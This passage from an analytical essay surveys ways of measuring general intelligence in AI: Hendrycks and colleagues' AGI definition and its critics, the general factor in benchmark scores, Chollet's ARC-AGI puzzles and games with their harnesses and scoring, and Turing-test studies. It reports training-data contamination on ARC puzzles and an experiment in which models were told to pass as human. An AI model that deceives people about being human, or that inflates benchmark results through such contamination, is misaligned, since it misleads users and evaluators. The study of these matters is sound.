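| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

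GPT-5 gained most in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and did not improve in memory storage. In-context learning doesn't count as storage, because what the model learns doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

Developers often get around this limit by giving a model a very long input, or by letting it search its old notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. They are right that a long input becomes expensive and unwieldy after weeks of work. But written notes may sometimes deserve to count, since many people couldn't say what they agreed at last month's meeting without looking it up. A fairer test would check whether the whole system still works well after weeks of new experience, however it stores that experience.

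The scores also depend on how the researchers ran the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for adapting to unstated rules, with card sorting as their example, while Haznitrama and colleagues found that it sorted cards about as well as people. One possible reason is that Hendrycks and colleagues used GPT-5's automatic mode, which adjusts how much reasoning the model does. This item is worth only 1% of the total score, but it shows that GPT-5 may fail a task in one setting and succeed in another.

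Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition on a website that gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is out of date as a measure of the best current systems. In October 2025, Khoja, a co-author of the paper, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering could close most of the gaps but that continual learning would need a breakthrough.

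### What an average hides

Fourati objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system could score 90% while being unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example and recommend reporting the ten separate scores along with the total.

Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages that treat low scores with increasing severity. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the average with exponent p is

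M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down further. If a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another, the result is 50% at p = 1, 30% at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean), and 18% at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 27% and 58% on the ordinary average (the figure for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version of the scores).

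The objection is sound, but 24% is no more trustworthy than 57%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its overall result would have been about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole percentage points of the total, each worth 10% of an ability, so their scoring is too coarse to reflect such a small difference. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, but percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, so the match may be a coincidence.

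A single severe weakness also may not rule out intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, yet his IQ was above average. He needed care for the rest of his life, which supports Fourati's view that such a gap can be crippling. But few people would say he had stopped being intelligent, and his IQ tests didn't show the gap.

### People as the yardstick

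Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026 (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). These faculties partly overlap with the abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. A system would get a separate result for each faculty, showing the percentage of people it outperforms.

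This would require a much better human comparison than 11 volunteers. Burnell and colleagues propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who would get the same instructions and tools as the machines. Their paper contains no human results, and the systems in its example charts are hypothetical. Many of the tests don't exist yet, and in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) the company announced a public competition to create them.

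Even with good data, it would be hard to decide what counts as human-level. One of the paper's hypothetical systems beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do the same. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the real share would be higher, but most adults would probably still fail. That makes it a strange test of whether a machine has the general intelligence of an ordinary adult.

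Human tests can also be unfair to machines in more basic ways. *A Definition of AGI* gives as much weight to moving a mouse pointer quickly as to planning. Burnell and colleagues accept that some features of human cognition may not matter for artificial systems. They also accept that these systems have abilities people lack, such as generating images directly, which a list based on human abilities would miss.

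Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nowhere else to start. This is a good reason to use human abilities when deciding what to test. A list that left out learning from experience, for example, would omit an ability that every known general intelligence has. But a test item that measures reasoning in people may not measure reasoning in a model, and some differences from people may not be deficiencies.

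One way to decide whether a difference matters is to ask what it stops the system from doing. An inability to rotate shapes mentally would be a serious problem for a robot packing a van, but might not matter for a program that checks contracts. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will be unable to do some things that most people can. They acknowledge that researchers still need to show this by experiment.

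## The general factor in model scores

An IQ test combines tasks as different as defining words and repeating digits into one score. People who do well on one task are usually better than average at the others, and the total would mean little if they weren't. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed that it is explained by a single underlying ability, which he called g for "general intelligence". Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

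Researchers have since looked for g in AI by treating each language model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They find it easily, and it is stronger than in people, but interpreting it is much harder.

### Extracting g from test scores

Suppose many people take three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.8. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. We first rescale each test to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Since the three tests are interchangeable here, the best weights are equal. For k tests that all correlate at r, the share of the variance that this first component captures is

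(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For the three tests this is (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or 87%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be a third.

Factor analysis, a slightly different method, divides each score into a part that comes from a common factor and a part specific to the test, including luck. In this example the common factor accounts for 80% of the variance. The first component accounts for 87% because it also includes some of what is specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

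Neither method can reveal why the tests correlate. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes g as a statistical pattern from g as a cause, such as Spearman's "mental energy". Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without such a cause. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, so they will correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. This is close to the correlation found in people, even though none of the 1,000 abilities is general.

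Another theory is that abilities strengthen one another as they develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument. The researcher Rogier Kievit says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* that the meaning of g is "still very much up for debate". The usefulness of g is less controversial, since it predicts people's education, health and performance at work.

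### What happens when models replace people

Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share them, and removed those that looked too similar, which left 591. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and professional knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected four separate groups of abilities under the general factor, as in theories of human intelligence, but found only one such group, which combined knowledge and reading.

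Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and all ten were closely related to a single factor. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI analysed benchmarks created since 2023. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so it estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. In the newest study, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and counted the same model at different reasoning settings as separate entries.

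| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | Principal components | About half |
| Zhu | 96 entries | 12 | Principal components | 79% |

In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores. Part of the difference between people and models comes from the tests. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, so luck has little effect on the scores, and models don't get tired. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of their tests involved spatial reasoning, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger factor.

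Some analyses find more than one factor. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon and colleagues identified eight skills from the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding which to keep. A lenient rule keeps any factor that explains more variance than one average test. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than those found in random data with the same number of models and tests.

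Even a very strong general factor would not show that any model is generally intelligent, because the factor describes how test-takers differ from one another, not how good they are. Researchers have found one in dogs and deer, and Ilić and Gignac found one in models that averaged only 18% on a set of school mathematics problems. Conversely, if every model were equally good at everything, there would be no differences to analyse and so no general factor.

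### Growth without a shared ability

Psychologists usually compare people of the same age because traits that increase with age can correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. In a school with pupils from 5 to 18, for example, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary. Collections of AI models have the same problem. Epoch AI gives the example of a test with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

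A hypothetical example shows how strong a factor this can create. A company's product has three separate modules, for translation, arithmetic and chess. The modules share no data or parameters, so nothing one learns can help another. The company trains eight versions of the product with a small computing budget and eight with a large one. Each module averages 40 points on its own test with the small budget and 80 with the large one. Luck then raises or lowers each module's score by 10 points, and the eight versions at each budget cover every combination of good and bad luck.

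The budget contributes a variance of 20² = 400 to every test, and luck adds 10² = 100. Only the budget affects all the tests together, so the correlation between any two tests is 400/500, or 0.8. These correlations match those in the earlier example, so the first component again captures 87% of the variance. Among the eight versions with the same budget, the correlations are zero and the general factor disappears.

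Real language models aren't built this way, since they use one set of parameters for every task. Extra computation may well improve everything *because* it improves some shared ability. But we would see a strong factor across models of different sizes either way.

Near copies of the same model could also inflate the correlations between tests. If a sample contained a hundred slight variations on a good model and a hundred on a bad one, almost any two tests would correlate nearly perfectly, although the evidence would come from only two models. Such copying doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the general factor. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models instead of 591. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the general factor's share of the variance explained by three factors rose from 74.5% to 90.2%.

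### One ability or many investments

Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and they train for many of them at once. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models get better at all the tasks because developers pay for all of that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

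Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in a second, much smaller component. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at working as agents, for example by operating a computer, but weak at questions about video and at the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". This looks like the result of Anthropic's decision to focus on coding agents. The component was only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence for the contingent world.

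Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following six months, and 64% among later models. But the last group contained only four models, and by then leading models were close to full marks on some of the tests, which left little variation to correlate.

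Krakauer also removed the general component from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation hidden by the general factor. However, the five tests had almost equal weights, so removing the component was nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be about −1/4 whether or not the models specialise. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and simple word problems with short programming tasks.

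### Taking out time and size

If release dates explained the whole factor, it should disappear once researchers adjust for them, as it does among the modular programs with equal budgets. Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Zhu found a drop from 74.5% to 59.6%, but his sample was so small that the true change could be anything from a slight rise to a 33-point drop. Some general factor remains in both studies. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, so adjusting for the date doesn't fully remove the effect of scale.

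Kearns (2025) adjusted for size directly in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis released as a preprint in February 2026. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. A standard five-factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the five explained together, and larger models tended to score higher on it. He then built a statistical model in which the number of parameters influences several abilities, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The largest factor's share fell to 41%, and the next factor's share was 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for size.

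His own results don't support quite so strong a conclusion. He also tried the S-shaped curve without information about size, and the largest factors had almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. So the dominant factor broke up mainly because he changed the curve. When he controlled for size in a simpler way, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, still about as high as in people. His model predicted scores on held-out tasks somewhat better than an older method did, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

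Adjusting for size may also remove part of the general ability we want to measure. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, and they compare this with evidence that denser connections between neurons are associated with greater ability in animals. If size makes models generally more able, then it is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation for the scores.

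### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac chose the neutral name "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether their factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and expertise. A pupil who studies harder than her classmates may come top in history, biology and French without being any quicker to understand something new. A model that has absorbed more text could likewise do better on every test. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai expect the usual ways of training and testing AI to produce achievement rather than intelligence, because a test of intelligence has to be new to whoever takes it.

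The 12 tests can't settle the matter, because most rely heavily on knowledge and, as Ilić and Gignac concede, none is a good measure of fluid ability. They recall that in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued a challenge in which experts on human intelligence would write an entirely new set of IQ tests. In the easier version, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. Detterman would call a machine intelligent only if it passed the harder version, using only the data and algorithms it already had.

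In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its average performance over a wide range of tasks, and deny that we need a hidden trait called intelligence to explain it. This is reasonable for someone choosing a model for tasks like those already tested. For other tasks, we need some reason to expect past success to carry over. Their mathematical argument assumes that new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, but we are often trying to find out whether a new task is similar enough to them.

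### Predicting performance on new tasks

Zhu tested how well general scores predict results on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, holding out one at a time. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, compared with 46% for release date and scale. The average must therefore contain useful information beyond those two factors. But the eleven benchmarks included the other three work-related ones, and developers could have trained for all four. Zhu did not run the harder test of holding out all four together.

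Less familiar tests might give a different result. Across ten models, Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between scores on picture matrices and average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the general factor doesn't extend to some kinds of reasoning. Epoch AI proposes checking whether the factor predicts performance on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

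An experiment could partly avoid this problem. Developers could give one copy of a model extra training in a single skill, such as chess, and give another copy the same amount of ordinary training. If the chess-trained copy also became better at contract law and medical diagnosis, that would be good evidence for a shared ability. If it improved only at chess, the contingent explanation would look more likely, at least for that kind of training.

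## Tests of how efficiently a system learns something new

Detterman's harder challenge called for a test that nobody had prepared the machine for. Chollet would also measure how much built-in knowledge and training data the machine needed to pass, since developers can increase its skill by adding either. Suppose a program stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough data, this program could master nearly any video game, but the data would never make it better at anything else.

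OpenAI trained OpenAI Five on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

### Difficulty, priors and experience

Without the weights for how much each task matters to us, Chollet's formula for efficiency in acquiring skills is roughly

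intelligence = average of [difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The average covers a *scope*, the set of tasks we have chosen to consider, and includes only training that brings the system to a chosen level of skill. *Priors* are the relevant information a system has before it starts a task, and *experience* is the relevant information it takes in while learning. *Difficulty* is how far the solution goes beyond the training examples. It is near zero if the shortest program that handles the examples also handles the new cases, and high if that program helps little with them.

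Chollet bases all three quantities on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, so nobody can calculate them exactly. To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, suppose two systems learn a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and needs 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. The second system is less efficient even though it needed less experience, because its priors already gave it most of what it needed.

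The scope matters because Chollet doesn't think any intelligence is universal, including ours. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. Chollet therefore treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within a scope.

### A puzzle with coloured grids

In the same paper he proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. Here is a small puzzle in that style, with R, G and B for red, green and blue cells and dots for empty ones.

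```
             Before      After

Example 1    RR....      RR....
             RR.B..      RR....

Example 2    G.BB.G      ..BB..
             G.B..G      ..B...

Test         B.RRR.      ?
             B.RR..
```

"Keep the largest shape" fits both examples, and on the test grid it leaves the five red cells. Three other rules fail on Example 2. "Erase the blue cells" fails because the blue cells stay, and "keep the most common colour" fails because the grid has four green cells and only three blue ones. "Keep the shape furthest to the left" also fails. The examples don't prove that "keep the largest shape" is the right rule, because "erase any shape with fewer than three cells" fits them equally well and gives the same answer on the test grid.

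To find the rule, a solver has to treat touching cells of one colour as a single object. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with similar priors, so he limited the puzzles to basic knowledge of this kind, such as knowledge of objects and simple geometry, which he thinks is close to what people are born with. Each puzzle also has its own rule and only a few examples, so neither memorised answers nor large amounts of training data should help much. He wanted to measure what psychologists call fluid ability.

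### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

Language models' scores on these puzzles rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won a 2020 contest with a score of about 20%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but the test puzzles were different.

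The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had set up with Mike Knoop to run contests on his puzzles, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles had the same format but required several successive steps of reasoning, and took people about 300 seconds each instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them, while the winner of that year's contest solved 24% of the hidden ones, at 20 cents per puzzle.

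By then developers had found a way to gain skill at the grids through training too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes how a model writes new puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the answers and trains on its own successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with both sets of puzzles, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as plain numbers. In its reasoning the model called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the correct colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this kind of contamination, because it comes from training on the same type of puzzle rather than on the answers.

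Contest teams largely solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the hidden part of the test and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. They have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. A language model gets a short prompt telling it that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what counts as winning. It has to learn the rest in context.

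Each game has several levels. A player can sometimes finish the first by chance, and later levels combine what she learned in earlier ones. Random play should beat any later level less than once in 10,000 tries. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

The games were also tested for similarity using a form of compression. Two games were probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The rest are harder and mostly work differently.

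### What "humans score 100%" means

At launch the foundation announced that humans score 100%, meaning that each game had somebody who could solve it, not that an average person scores 100%. The foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and paid them a fixed fee of over $100 plus $5 for every game they solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 458. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game went into the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level.

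Individual players did much worse. In the foundation's records for the public games, which are the easier ones, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The sample is far better than the 9 or 11 volunteers in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, but the baseline for each game still comes from only about ten people.

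### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, a system that finishes in 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, one that finishes in 40 actions scores 25%, and one that never finishes scores zero. The squaring is meant to penalize systems that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a player who matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%.

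Low scores under this formula are easy to misread, because a system that finished every level of every game would score only 11% if it took three times as many actions as the baseline.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level. In April the foundation changed it to the median player's, partly because in one game an unlucky early choice could make the second-best result impossible to match. It also added a limited bonus for beating the baseline, so that one poor level would no longer spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

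The median covers only people who completed the level, so matching it on every level of every game means doing much better than the average tester. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At the launch, no leading model scored above 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. Scores then rose quickly. The foundation now reports scores for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own methods to preserve the model's private reasoning and summarise long conversations.

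| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December scores come from Faisal, and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

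With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they have understood it, to play it in about as few actions as people do.

They are expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the benchmark, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted.

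### What the harness gap means

OpenAI investigated the harness because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, while some levels take about 50 actions.

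When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should use the same settings as its own products, since it trains its models to work that way.

The foundation kept its harness plain because it wanted a like-for-like comparison between companies and worried that scores from a more elaborate harness would reflect the intelligence of whoever built it. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also notes that its human players managed without any briefing or outside tools, and it thinks a future AGI should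 be able to cope with the standard harness.

OpenAI seems right about these settings, because they aren't specific to grid games, so they aren't the kind of help the foundation was worried about, and a person playing a game remembers why she made her last move. But the standard harness does let a model write notes about anything, and a person who knew she was about to forget her thoughts would soon learn to take good notes. GPT-6 Astra evidently didn't take good enough ones, so part of the gap is a real failure to adapt to unfamiliar working conditions.

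The adapter may not have improved the score mainly by preserving reasoning. It raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", when the model should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

The models themselves also improved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with OpenAI's preferred settings. About two months later, GPT-6 Astra got nearly everything right on harder games.

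### Systems that write down the rules

Before the launch, the foundation held a preview contest using a few of the games. The winning entry scored 12.58%. It used a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those actions, so its method was mostly a well-directed search. The most successful systems since then write down hypotheses about the rules.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that makes a language model do this in code. Suppose the model presses a key and a blue square moves up four cells. It writes a program in which that key always moves the square up four cells, and uses the program to predict the next grid. The next time, the prediction is wrong because the square stops at a grey line. The model adds a rule that grey lines block the square, and checks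 the new program against all the moves so far. Once the program reproduces them all, the system can look for a winning sequence by running the program, which uses no actions in the game.

With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Two Claude models together scored about 99%. The procedure was somewhat generous, because Schema replayed any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. Anyone building a harness can also study the public games. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's parameters were the same in both harnesses, so it must already have been able to propose good rules when prompted to write them down and test them.

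GPT-6 Astra does something similar without such a harness. In the standard harness, it invented a shorthand for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving coloured parts in a certain order. The foundation also tested the model in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way around. It then added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

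Smaller models can use the method too. ARC Prize gave its first prize in June to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

These results count against Larson's view that learning from data can't supply hypotheses. He could reply that the games are an easy test of forming hypotheses, since a designer built each one from fixed rules for people to work out in under twenty minutes.

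### Starting with much less

Two much smaller projects show how far a system can get without pretraining on text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network, starting from random weights, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data contained only about a thousand puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not their final answers. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3, a far larger network trained on far more data, had solved none. Vakde's network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, that has since reached 35.69% on that contest's public leaderboard.

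*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. For each puzzle, AlexNot looks for a program that compresses the grids as much as possible. It keeps a population of candidate programs, varies the better ones, and uses built-in pattern-matchers for basic knowledge to decide what to try. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, for about $0.000035 each. The neural network that won the previous year's contest had scored 24%. Combined with AlexNot, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger think this supports combining neural networks with symbolic programs, but they don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic ones.

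These systems are hard to rank by Chollet's formula. Vakde's network has weak priors and very little experience, which should count heavily in its favour on the puzzles it solves. AlexNot has even less experience, but people wrote its priors by hand, and Chollet counts those too. Both systems also fail on most of ARC-AGI-2, and weak priors and little experience don't raise a system's score on a task it can't learn.

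### Whether the results meet Chollet's definition

GPT-6 Astra learns these games more efficiently than people do by the foundation's measure, which counts only actions inside the game. In Chollet's formula, the denominator also includes any relevant information the model got from earlier training. That information counts as experience if we start from the untrained network, and as priors if we start from the finished model. Language models train on far more words than people ever hear, so GPT-6 Astra could be like the second system in the made-up example, which needed less experience only because it started with more prior knowledge.

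The best reply is that only relevant information counts. The designers tried hard to make the games unlike anything else, so knowing chemistry or French shouldn't reduce a model's score. The human players also started with experience, since they had spent decades watching objects move and collide, and some had presumably played a lot of video games.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the models practised. The foundation warns in its own paper that a developer could train a model on large numbers of artificial games resembling ARC-AGI-3. The private games would still be new to such a model, but it would have practised working out unfamiliar grid games. Outsiders can't check whether this happened. The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months could reflect this kind of practice, a broader improvement in learning, or both. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model,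 only one of them with such games, and comparing their scores.

The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls GPT-6 Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim the model is AGI. It had said at the launch that full marks would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that the foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

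The foundation's position is consistent. Its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, so a system that masters a set of 135 games would still fall short if it learned even one other skill much less efficiently than people do. Some people will still see this as moving the goalposts, especially since the foundation released its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt," and models have since closed the gap that the data showed. If models keep mastering each new test within months, it will become harder to believe that there are many skills left that people learn much more efficiently.

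## The senses in which a machine can be called intelligent

Some philosophers would deny that a machine was intelligent even if it mastered every test, because they don't think intelligence consists in doing well at things. Others can't see what else the word could mean. People who agree on a model's scores can therefore disagree about whether it is intelligent.

### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince her that it is the human. The machine passes if she can't reliably tell them apart. She can ask about anything, so a machine that can only talk about chess should fail. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) points out that Turing compared the game to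 an oral exam, which shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with university students and online participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then judged which was the human. The researchers instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and in some games they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, served as a baseline.

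| Program | Persona | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The GPT-4.5 result, first published in March 2025, means that interrogators usually mistook the model for the human and the human for the model. More time helped them only a little. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that in fifteen-minute games interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%.

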